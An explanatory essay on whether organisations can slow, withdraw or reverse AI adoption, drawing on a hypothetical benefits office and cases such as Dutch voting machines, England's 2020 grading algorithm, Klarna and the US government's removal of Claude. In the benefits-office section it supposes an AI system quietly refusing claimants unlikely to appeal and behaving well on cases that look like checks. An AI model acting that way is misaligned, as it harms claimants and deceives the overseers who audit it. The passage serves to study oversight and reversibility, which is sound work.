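# Slowing or reversing the adoption of AI, and the case for conservative caution

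## What would it mean to slow or reverse the adoption of AI?

Adopting artificial intelligence (AI) means putting AI systems to work in an organisation or sector, as when a hospital starts using one to read scans or a ministry starts using one to pick out benefit claims for checking. Developing AI means training and improving the models themselves. Proposals to slow AI often treat the two as one. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes calls from experts and commentators to slow or pause "the development and adoption of AI technologies". But a country could bar AI from its courtrooms while its laboratories trained ever larger models. Whether a society can turn back from AI is mostly a question about adoption, since firms and governments could go on installing existing models for years even if every laboratory stopped training new ones tomorrow.

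Four different things can happen to adoption when people lose confidence in it:

- Slowing: organisations keep adopting AI, but at a lower rate or for fewer kinds of work.
- Pausing: no new organisation adopts it for a time, while existing users carry on.
- Withdrawal: an organisation stops using a system it had adopted, whatever takes its place. That may be another supplier's AI, simpler software, or nothing at all.
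- Restoration: an organisation withdraws a system and the earlier institution or practice returns in working order.

Withdrawing AI amounts to going back only if the earlier way of doing things is restored. A school that bans a chatbot has withdrawn it, but it has restored its old way of teaching only if pupils write their own essays again and teachers can again judge pupils by them. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as their example of adoption that can't be reversed. They suppose, without offering evidence, that once secondary schools have language models, it may be impossible to roll back their use even after the harm to learning becomes clear.

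### How far adoption has gone

In the United States, 24.6% of businesses with employees used AI in early October 2026, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of Census Bureau results kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. The share rose faster on Germany's own measure, where 37% of firms with ten or more staff use AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier. Among German firms with 250 or more staff, the share is 73%, according to the same Federal Statistical Office (Destatis) release, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The two countries' figures are not comparable because the American one includes the smallest firms.

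These numbers depend on what counts as use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked American firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services"; it now asks about any business function. U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this includes simple tasks such as drafting emails. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the software developer Willison (2026) charted the effect for firms with 250 or more employees. Around 12% said yes under the old wording in September 2025, and around 30% under the new wording by February 2026. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, so the next comparison will also be unreliable.

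Counting workers gives a still higher figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data, found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a separate survey of individuals from November 2025, in which about 41% used generative AI for work. Different survey methods may explain part of the gap between 32% and 41%. Another part is probably people using tools that their employer never chose, in which case there is no adoption decision to reverse.

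Most of this use is still shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A firm like that could probably stop using AI with little disruption. Stopping would be harder for organisations that have reorganised themselves around an AI system, and a headline adoption rate doesn't show how many there are.

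### A benefits office hands over its claims

A hypothetical benefits office employs 200 caseworkers, who each decide 20 claims a week, just enough to keep pace with the 4,000 that arrive. Its ministry is under pressure over payment errors and wage costs. After a successful trial, the office hands the decisions to an AI system. Over the next two years it lets 160 caseworkers go, keeps 40 for appeals and awkward cases, and stops training new ones.

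Real benefits offices face the same pressures, although the ones below have not gone nearly so far. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that US states, which risk financial penalties if their food-stamp programmes make too many payment errors, are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to catch mistakes before benefits go out. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), New Zealand's Public Service Association, a trade union with an obvious interest in the matter, complains that the social development ministry is expanding automated decision-making after shedding hundreds of staff and no longer has the people to monitor it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has been more careful. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department is testing a model that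 selects claims for review while staff make every decision, and that its most senior official told critics it would consider alternatives if the model performed badly.

In the third year, the invented office comes to distrust its system. A system is untrustworthy for a task when people cannot properly rely on it to do that task. The reasons vary, and the sensible response depends on which one applies.

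**It makes errors.** The system might misread irregular earnings and refuse people who qualify. The office can measure this by having caseworkers redo a random sample of decisions and comparing the results. If the fault is confined to claimants with irregular earnings, the office can send those claims to humans and have the supplier fix the system. Errors alone are a weak reason for going back, because caseworkers make them too. The office should compare the system's error rate with that of the older method, which often has an unimpressive record. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the British trial, says that only 21% of the department's claim reviews find a payment error. It also says that earlier departmental tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad. The office should therefore check who bears the errors as well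 as how many there are.

**It pursues aims its users did not set.** Suppose the supplier trained the system to close cases quickly with few appeals, and the system learned to refuse people who are unlikely to appeal. Sampling is much less reassuring here, because the office would be checking for mistakes rather than for a consistent policy it never chose. A sufficiently capable system might also behave well on exactly the cases that look like checks. Sending one category of claims to humans does not help if nobody knows which categories are affected. It is prudent to cut the system's access to payments first and investigate afterwards. A replacement that the supplier trained the same way may well have the same fault.

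**Nobody can hold the system to account.** The decisions may all be correct, but no official can explain a refusal to the claimant or overturn it. A more accurate model would not fix this, because the problem is institutional. The office needs to give reasons that claimants can contest and name a person who answers for the result. It might keep using the system for advice and have people make the decisions again. Even then, claimants may not learn why the model picked out their claims. The British department says it must keep some of its model's selection criteria confidential to protect the benefit system.

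### How far the office can go back

Suppose the office finds the hidden policy of refusing people who will not appeal, and the minister wants the caseworkers back. Adoption is more or less reversible depending on how cheaply, quickly and completely an organisation can undo it. Reversibility varies along at least three dimensions.

The technical requirement for reversing adoption is that someone can switch the system off, and in this case someone can do so that afternoon. The office also needs its case files in a form that people can read and work from, which is less certain if the supplier's software has stored them for two years.

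Organisationally, reversing adoption depends on whether anyone else can do the work. The 40 remaining caseworkers can decide 800 claims a week if they drop everything else, while 4,000 arrive. If recruiting and training the other 160 takes six months, about 83,000 claims pile up. The original staff of 200 could only keep pace with new claims, so to clear the backlog the office would temporarily need more staff than it had before it adopted AI. Recovery also depends on the 40 still being good at deciding ordinary claims, which they have not done for two years. Deskilling, the loss of human ability at a task that a machine has taken over, would make recovery harder. So would lock-in, where switching away has become so expensive or disruptive that users stay with a technology they would not choose afresh.

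A fallback is the people, skills, records and procedures kept ready for when a system is off, and a real outage gives some idea of what one can do. In 2026 a cyber-attack forced the British department's systems offline for days. The attack had nothing to do with withdrawing AI, but it tested what the department could do without its ordinary computer systems. According to Deschide.md's *Atacul cibernetic de la Departamentul Muncă și Pensii din Marea Britanie*, regular payments continued and the department moved 600 civil servants to telephone lines; people could not make new claims online, but staff told them that they could backdate their claims later. Some claimants still reported missed or late payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026), an entry in a list of AI incidents. So a large department could keep most existing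 payments going for a few days, at least. The invented office faces the much harder test of deciding new claims by hand for months.

Adoption is politically reversible only if someone can decide to go back and enforce that decision. The caseworkers who spotted the pattern may have no one to report it to. The minister may have the authority but still face the pressures over errors and wages that led to adoption, as well as a contract with two years left.

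*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on how institutions keep control of AI, describes two hypothetical hospitals that are each stuck with an AI system for a different reason. In the first, an oversight committee can order the system's suspension, but the hospital has no safe way of running the service without it, so more legal authority would not help. In the second, switching to something else is technically easy, but no responsible body has to listen to a well-founded complaint, so spare staff would not help. The first hospital lacks what Tran calls "retained option value", which means that a workable alternative survives the commitment. The second lacks "authoritative corrigibility", which means that evidence of a fault reaches somebody with the power to act on it.

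Tran is also usefully strict about what counts as an alternative. A contractual right to terminate or a list of other vendors is weak evidence that an organisation can leave. A tested migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise are stronger evidence. Feasibility also depends on the particular decision, the acceptable standard of service, and the resources and time available. By that test, the invented office may be able to reverse its adoption in two years but not in two weeks, and the shorter period will matter most to claimants who owe rent on Friday.

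### Two arguments that pull against each other

People who are uneasy about AI tend to hear the reassurance that we can return to what we had if the technology proves untrustworthy.

1. The older institutions did the work acceptably before AI.
2. If an AI system is untrustworthy, the people responsible will find out in time.
3. They will then have both the power and the will to withdraw it.
4. The older institutions can return to working order at a bearable cost and within a bearable time.

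Conclusion (replacement): distrusted AI can be replaced by the older institutions.

The other claim is a defence of holding back.

1. A powerful new intelligence may prove untrustworthy in ways that nobody can detect before wide use.
2. Adoption is hard to undo, so some of the harm would continue after people discovered it.
3. The older institutions work tolerably well, and waiting costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

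Conclusion (reluctance): it is reasonable to be reluctant to adopt AI until more is known.

The fourth premise of the replacement argument conflicts with the second premise of the reluctance argument. The easier it is to restore the caseworkers, the less reason the office has to hesitate before trying the AI system. If the office cannot restore them, hesitation seems wise, but then nobody should tell the public that the office can always go back.

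In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy has some probability of being unable to return to the old technology after a disaster, and the expected loss that counts against adopting is proportional to that probability. If that probability is zero, the best policy is to adopt the new technology as soon as it produces more than the old one. But in the model, everyone recognises the disaster the moment it strikes, and every sector able to switch back does so immediately and for free, neither of which was true of the benefits office.

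The two conclusions therefore do not strictly contradict each other. Reversing a system does not undo what it did while it ran. A family that lost its home over a wrongful refusal in the second year gains little if the old system is perfectly restored in the fourth, so some reason for reluctance remains even if the replacement argument is entirely sound. Reluctance can also rest on other grounds, such as a conservative presumption that existing institutions deserve the benefit of the doubt and that whoever proposes a change must justify it. The answer will differ between sectors. A firm whose executives use a chatbot for an hour and a half a week is in a different position from an office that has dismissed four-fifths of its caseworkers.

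Both arguments depend on the older institutions having been reasonably good. If the 200 caseworkers used to refuse one deserving claimant in five, restoring them is a poor remedy, and waiting for a better system also harms people.

Whether an office can go back to human caseworkers also depends partly on how confident its managers are that it can. Confident managers have little reason to pay for spare caseworkers, but the office can't go back without them. A reluctant office that hands over a quarter of its claims and has people decide the rest keeps most of its ability to go back, but it forgoes most of the wage savings, which were a large part of the reason for adopting the system.

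## Have institutions gone back to older methods after losing trust in a technology?

Institutions have gone back to older methods several times, but often only partly. Most of the cases below involve technologies much simpler than today's AI, such as voting computers and satellite navigation. They are a fairly easy test of whether institutions can reverse course, since a society that struggled to give up voting computers would probably struggle more with AI.

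### Voting on paper again

The Netherlands made one of the most complete returns. Its government promoted electronic voting machines from 1994, and local councils liked them because they gave fast results and needed fewer polling stations. Jacobs and Pieters (2009), in *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*, recount how little attention anyone paid to checking the count. The official requirements of 1997 did not mention recounts at all. (Jacobs is not a neutral historian here, as he sat on a commission that later advised replacing the machines.)

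In 2006 a pressure group called "We don't trust voting computers" took apart some voting machines made by Nedap, the main supplier. It presented its results on national television that October, seven weeks before a general election. Anyone who swapped the program chips could make a machine miscount, quite possibly without anyone noticing, and an eavesdropper could tell how people were voting from radio signals emitted by the display.

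The minister first tried to repair the system with new chips and seals. The intelligence service then found that a second make of machine leaked far more, enough that someone outside the polling station might reconstruct the whole screen. Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended those machines, and the suspension affected about 10% of voters. Some districts got spare Nedap machines and others used paper.

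The rest of the return to paper took about 18 months. In September 2007 a commission proposed machines that would print a ballot for the voter to check. The government announced the same day that it would withdraw its rule for approving voting machines, according to NDI's *Netherlands* (2013), a case history from an American democracy-promotion institute. Four days later an Amsterdam court decertified the Nedap machines in a case that the pressure group had brought. Engineers then built a ballot printer shielded against eavesdropping, but it weighed almost 100 kilograms. In May 2008 the government settled on paper, and parliament also rejected a plan to let poll workers count the paper votes by machine. The Dutch restored hand counting partly because nobody could build an acceptable replacement for the old machines.

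Jacobs and Pieters foresaw slower results on election night as the drawback of returning to paper ballots. In 2013 the minister was considering voting computers for the 2017 parliamentary election, according to *Committee to assess electronic voting* (2013), a notice from the Kiesraad, the Dutch electoral council. Dutch voters still used paper ballots in 2017.

Germany had much less to undo. It first used electronic voting machines in the 1999 European election, according to *Voting machines*, a page from the federal returning officer (Bundeswahlleiterin). Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009) reports that 39 voting districts used them in the 2005 federal election. In March 2009, after two complaints about that election, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that using the machines had been unconstitutional. According to the court's press release, *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag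 election unconstitutional* (2009), citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without specialist knowledge, and official testing of the machines could not substitute for that check.

The court had no sign that any machine had malfunctioned, and it let the 2005 result stand. It also allowed for machines that record each vote in a second form that people can check. This standard is demanding, and it is useful because faults in some automated systems have gone unnoticed for years. Germany probably gave up little by meeting it, since the court pointed out that officials could usually produce a provisional result within hours without machines.

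The United States took longer and spent more. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, estimates that almost a quarter of Election Day voters in 2016 used machines that kept no paper record. Russian cyberattacks on election infrastructure that year drew attention to long-standing worries about these machines, and states replaced most of them with help from over $800 million in federal funding, the center reports. By 2024, over 98% of election jurisdictions used paper ballots or equipment that produces an auditable paper record, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2025). Only 80 jurisdictions, in three states, still reported any paperless systems.

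This was a smaller reversal than the Dutch one. American officials still count most votes by machine, but they now have paper records to check the machines against. For many purposes that may be the better outcome, because it addresses the reason for distrust and keeps most of the convenience.

### England drops its exam algorithm

England's government reversed itself much faster, in four days. It had cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic, including A-levels, the school-leaving exams that universities use for admission. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to submit grades and rankings for their pupils. It then adjusted the grades with a statistical model to keep national results broadly in line with earlier years.

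When A-level results came out on 13 August, the model had lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments by one or more grades (Research Live, *Statistics body calls for exam results review*). On 17 August the government announced in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* (2020) that pupils would receive their teachers' grades, or the calculated grade where that was higher. The education secretary said the model had produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve. Taylor (2020) apologised in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* for the anguish and for the burden that appeals had put on teachers.

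It is less clear who made the decision. The announcement said the government and Ofqual had agreed it jointly, but two days later a ministry statement implied that Ofqual had decided and the ministry had agreed. In a hearing transcript published by UK Parliament, a questioner suggested to Taylor that "perhaps there is not just one clear authority making the final decision".

England withdrew its grading model in August 2020 but could not bring back exams that month, so it used teachers' grades, which had been one of the model's inputs. Exams returned in 2022, but the old grading standard took longer. The share of A-level grades at A or above was 25.2% in 2019. Schools Week's *A-level results 2023* (2023) puts the peak at 44.3% in 2021, when teachers again set the grades, followed by 35.9% in 2022 and 26.5% in 2023. Ofqual's *Guide to AS and A level results for England, summer 2023* (2023)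 describes the 2023 figure as a return to pre-pandemic grading under a two-year plan. Schools Week's *A-level results 2024* (2024) found that the proportion of A* grades, the highest, was still 20% higher in 2024 than in 2019.

Withdrawing the algorithm did not cause all of this grade inflation, since the pandemic would have disrupted grading anyway. But it immediately put some of the burden on universities. More pupils met the terms of their offers, so the government moved to lift its limits on student numbers and told universities to honour every offer.

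The episode may also have made other officials more wary. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation worried in *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* that public bodies had become less willing to use statistical models for fear of a public backlash. If so, adopting a technology badly can discourage good uses of it as well as bad ones.

### The US Navy relearns the stars

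The US Navy brought back celestial navigation while continuing to use satellite positioning (GPS), which had displaced it. Celestial navigation means working out a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun, moon and stars with a sextant. The skill looked redundant once GPS could locate a ship to within feet. The Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015) reports that the Naval Academy cut its full course in 1998 and that the Navy ended all training in the fleet in 2006. The Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), says the Academy removed the subject in 2006. The dates may differ because some lessons continued after the full course ended.

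The U.S. Navy resumed training in celestial navigation because it worried that an enemy might disable GPS and that ships had no backup, although GPS had not failed. Training resumed for ships' navigators in 2011 and, at the direction of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, for Naval Academy students in 2015.

At first the Academy restored only three hours on the subject within a broader course, mostly slides, homework and tests. A spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, that students learned the theory but not how to use a sextant. The Navy's Surface Warfare School gave officers 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice.

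The revival of celestial navigation has lasted and grown. In 2026 the Navy's course for ships' navigators runs for seven weeks, up from five in 2025, and includes sextant practice, according to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. The course also covers modern electronic systems, so not all of the added time is for celestial navigation. Ships crossing open ocean must now practise celestial navigation on the way. In a harder test, the crew of the USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to the San Diego area, including six days without GPS or electronic systems, according to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*.

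These are the Navy's own reports and naturally flattering, but the Essex voyage is much better evidence of a working fallback than a line in a training manual. The fallback is still less accurate than the system it backs up. A skilled navigator can fix a position to within about 1.5 miles, which is fine in mid-ocean but dangerous near rocks. The course supervisor also claims that sailors who learn the manual method first are better at noticing when the electronic display looks wrong.

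### Sweden protects its cash

Nine in ten purchases in Sweden are digital, according to *Ny lag om kontanter 2026*, an article on the Swedish business news site Dagens PS. *Can shops refuse to accept cash?*, from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, explains that until July 2026 shops could generally refuse cash because the law let buyers and sellers agree on the means of payment. The government came to see this as a problem because some people can't use digital payments, and a cyberattack or power cut could stop everyone else from using them too. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that the Riksbank advised households to hold 1,000 kronor (about €93) in cash per adult in case of disruption, crisis or war.

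The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, backed a duty to accept cash in *Introduce obligation to accept cash and strengthen banks' responsibility for cash*, its response to an official inquiry. Parliament has passed such a duty. Since 1 July 2026, food shops and pharmacies with staffed checkouts have had to take cash, with some exceptions, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*. Banks must also give consumers enough places to deposit cash. Parliament has tried only to keep the older method working alongside digital payment, not to reverse the move to digital.

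Keeping cash usable takes more than a law about shops. Companies also have to transport notes, fill machines and collect each day's takings, and few in Sweden still do. In 2025 Bankomat, the bank-owned company that runs cash machines, took over its own transport from the specialist firm Loomis. Between May and September, up to 30% of its machines were out of service at certain times, according to Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026).

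The banks nevertheless met their legal target for access to withdrawals. One county authority thinks they did so largely by counting tills in ICA supermarkets, which make up about 41% of the official withdrawal points. Only customers of two banks can withdraw cash there, and only if the shop has enough in the till. Meeting a legal target can therefore make a fallback look much better than it is. The central bank has been rebuilding some capacity itself, with five cash depots and new reserve stocks of banknotes, according to Riksbank's *Aino Bunge* (2026).

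It is too early to say whether the new law will work. The day before it took effect, Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) reported that a grocery shop was still refusing cash.

### Handwritten and oral exams

The case closest to AI is the return of supervised exams. Because chatbots can write passable essays, an essay written at home no longer shows that the student could have written it. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported rising sales of blue books, the paper booklets that American students use for handwritten exams. Sales rose that school year by more than 30% at Texas A&M University and nearly 50% at the University of Florida, and by 80% over two years at the University of California, Berkeley.

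The rise in booklet sales at three campuses is suggestive but weak evidence of a return to older methods. It doesn't show what share of courses changed, and some of it may be recovery from the years of remote teaching.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, which examines trainee accountants worldwide, announced in late 2025 that it would end most remote exams from March 2026 because it could not keep up with cheating. It had introduced remote exams only a few years earlier, during the pandemic, and still used the test centres to which it was returning.

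Oral exams are harder to bring back because they take so much staff time. A lecturer who gives each of 200 students a 25-minute oral needs about 83 hours, before any marking. In late 2025, Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, described using an AI voice agent to examine 36 students for about $15 in total. Students again have to explain themselves aloud, but this counts as a return to the older method only if the examiner doesn't have to be a teacher.

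### Japan's guns, and how selective such lists are

People who argue that societies can give up a powerful technology sometimes cite Japan. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese took up firearms enthusiastically after the Portuguese brought them in 1543, used them on a large scale in that century's wars, and then largely went back to the sword under the Tokugawa shoguns. Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind, and wanted the story to show that people can choose to give up a military technology.

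Historians of Japan have objected that the guns never disappeared. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes how villagers kept them to hunt and to drive animals off their crops. Peace also explains much of the decline in military use, since Japan fought no major war for about two centuries after 1638. The shoguns did deliberately restrict gun-making, but Japan is still a poor precedent for restoration, because rulers who limit weapons in peacetime have not necessarily lost trust in them, and the country rearmed with modern guns after American warships arrived in 1853.

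Lists of precedents are selective even when each item is sound. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, lists many technologies that people have held back, including human cloning, genetically modified food and nuclear power. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, suggests that we may underestimate how common restraint is, because a technology that nobody pursued leaves less of a trace than one that spread.

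Maas may well be right about technologies that people never built, but the bias probably runs the other way for restoration. A government that scraps its voting machines makes the news, as does a firm that rehires the staff it replaced with AI, while an organisation that keeps using a system it distrusts gets little notice. Grace's examples are also mostly technologies that societies kept out or limited, which is easier than removing one that people already depend on. To know how often restoration works, we would need to count the distrusted technologies that stayed in use as well as those that were abandoned.

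### What the successful returns had in common

With that caution, the successes share some features. People still knew the old method, one authority could order the return, and rivals gained little by refusing to go back. Each was wholly or partly missing in at least one case, which gives some idea of how much it matters.

The Navy came closest to forgetting its old method, celestial navigation. A private foundation that kept the skill alive disbanded in 2002 because, as its founder told the Los Angeles Times, the old navigators had all died. But the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching the subject, and one of its instructors shared his materials with the Naval Academy. An institution can therefore recover a lost skill, provided that another institution has kept it. If most hospitals or law firms adopt similar AI systems at about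 the same time, there may be no other institution to learn from. Returning to an old method also takes time, even when people remember how to use it. England still had people who knew how to run exams in August 2020, but they couldn't have held them in time.

In the United States, each state chooses its own voting machines. The country still replaced nearly all its paperless ones, but this took about eight years and a large federal subsidy. Louisiana has tried for years to update its equipment, but political infighting and complaints from bidders have hampered the effort, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Divided authority therefore seems to make a return to older methods slow and uneven, but not impossible. England reversed course within four days despite a dispute about who was in charge, perhaps because both bodies were under the same public pressure.

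Swedish shops are the clearest case of competitors gaining by not going back to an older method. A shop that refuses cash avoids the trouble of handling it, while a shop that accepts cash for the sake of national resilience bears the cost of a benefit everyone shares. Shops therefore had little reason to go back on their own, and parliament had to compel them. A Dutch town that kept its voting machines would have gained no comparable advantage over its neighbours. A benefits office is more like the Dutch town, because it does not compete for claimants. An insurer that went back to human claims handlers would be more like the Swedish shop, because its rivals could keep their AI systems and charge less.

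## What happens when organisations withdraw AI they have already adopted?

Organisations that regret how they adopted AI have mostly kept the AI and brought back some of the people. News reports often describe a company as giving up on AI whether it dropped the tool, only cancelled the job cuts that came with it, or only moved some of the work back to people.

### Commonwealth Bank cancels its redundancies

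In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's biggest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a "voice bot", an AI system that answers telephone calls. These were half of the 90 job cuts it had announced, according to Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025). The Market Online's *'Not redundant': CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that the bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased and managers had to offer overtime. A press release from the Finance Sector Union, which represents the workers, *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, adds that the bank put team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

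On 21 August the bank reversed its decision to cut the 45 jobs. It confirmed to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed them. Its chief executive said the bank had apologised and that staff could stay or take voluntary redundancy, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

The bank reversed the redundancies but appears to have kept the voice bot. It isn't clear that the bot worked badly. The bank admitted misjudging how much work would be left for people, which it could have done even if the bot had answered every question correctly.

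This reversal was about as easy as one can be. Only weeks had passed, and many of the staff had presumably not left yet, so the bank could offer them their own jobs back. Even so, it took a union and a tribunal. Staff could see that calls were rising, and they could take that evidence to both bodies when the bank claimed the opposite.

### Ford hires its "gray beards"

In June 2026 Ford said it had brought in about 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years. Its automated quality systems were not solving long-running problems that had cost it billions of dollars. Charles Poon, a vice president, said the company had wrongly believed that introducing AI and feeding in its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Some of Ford's most experienced engineers had also left before it could use their knowledge in the automated systems, according to MIT Sloan Management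 Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*.

There is only weak evidence that Ford sacked 350 engineers, replaced them with AI and then took them back, as headlines like that one suggest. The same article describes the 350 as "new or rehires". *Ford moves to rehire veteran engineers after AI falls short on quality* (Kavermann) relays a Bloomberg report that many were former Ford employees or specialists from its suppliers. *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After AI Misses Quality Marks* (Reid) says that Ford "rehired, recruited, and promoted" them, in which case some had never left. It is also unclear how many of the former employees had left because of AI, since experienced engineers also retire or change jobs.

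Ford kept its AI tools but changed the division of labour around them, hiring 350 veteran engineers (Rogelberg, 2026). AI remains central to Ford's operations, and the veterans lead troubleshooting sessions and have overhauled the tools to flag defects before parts reach the assembly line (Quartz, 2026). They also train younger engineers. Ford said it hired them for this mentoring and for the prospect of large productivity gains from AI (Rogelberg, 2026).

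Ford may therefore be fixing its use of AI in order to expand it. If the veterans can put what they know into the software, the company may need fewer people like them later. Motor1 similarly warns that the hiring may be only a temporary victory for human workers.

### Klarna promises a human

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. The average conversation had fallen from 11 minutes to two and repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%, according to Fortune (2024). The company also said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents.

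In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a human. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that he was also ending a hiring pause that had lasted more than a year.

Klarna's reversal was narrow. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company would still not replace employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents for its outsourcing division. *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, an article in the trade publication CX Today, argues that the company was refining its use of AI. Klarna gave customers back the chance to talk to a person, which matters to them, but it used freelancers and did not bring back the permanent jobs.

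Klarna's published figures had all pointed towards success. Conversations were shorter and there were fewer repeat inquiries, which looked like better service, but 15 months later the chief executive concluded that quality had suffered.

### The US government removes one supplier's AI

In 2026 the US government tried to remove Claude altogether, a step none of these companies had taken with an AI product. Claude is a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic, and government bodies had used it since 2024, including for classified work.

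On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The order followed a contract dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to firms from hostile countries.

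Civilian agencies could easily remove Claude where staff used it as a separate tool and had something similar to switch to. About 100 Treasury engineers had used it to write code, and a spokesman cited in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* said they had moved easily to products from OpenAI and Google. The State Department had built its internal chatbot on several companies' models, so it could remove Claude and keep the chatbot running. NASA had one Claude-based chatbot in a pilot and planned another, and it was less clear what could replace Claude there.

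A court interrupted the removal before it had gone very far. By late March, six agencies had ended contracts or stopped using the technology, and ten more still had contracts or used it through other suppliers, according to a count Anthropic gave to the court, reported in FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, then blocked the ban while the case continued. The health department, which had given Claude to all its staff in December and disabled it in February, restored their access. TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access* reports that their earlier conversations were still there.

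In October the government's purchasing agency signed an expanded agreement that offers agencies a 40% discount on Claude. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that Anthropic says use in federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year, and that nobody has independently verified this. Outside the military, then, the withdrawal mostly failed for legal reasons. In the meantime, agencies had shown that they could switch a chatbot off and back on quite quickly.

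Hegseth's six-month deadline for the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's products passed in late August. On 10 September a senior official, Emil Michael, told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, more than five weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

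The Pentagon made that statement only after the BBC asked about continuing use. Several people familiar with the matter had told the BBC that the department was still using Claude the week before, in intelligence work and in military operations against Iran. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which republishes the BBC's report, describes Claude as part of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts used Maven to sort satellite images and drone footage, then used Claude and other models on the data for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Michael had said that the department moved all Maven work to other models "months ago", which seems inconsistent with what the BBC's sources said.

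Lauren Kahn, a former defence official who now studies security and technology at Georgetown University, took the delay as evidence that such systems are "not just plug and play". She is probably right, but technical difficulty may not explain the whole delay. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth set the deadline, making it a bad time to change how analysts worked. Judge Lin's order in March also barred the department from enforcing the designation at issue in her court, so officials had some reason to wait.

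The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply risk under two laws, and courts ruled differently on each designation. On 27 August Judge Lin permanently blocked one as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but not that it could punish one for such criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its systems and from defence contract work, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* explains.

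On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request in November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the same court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

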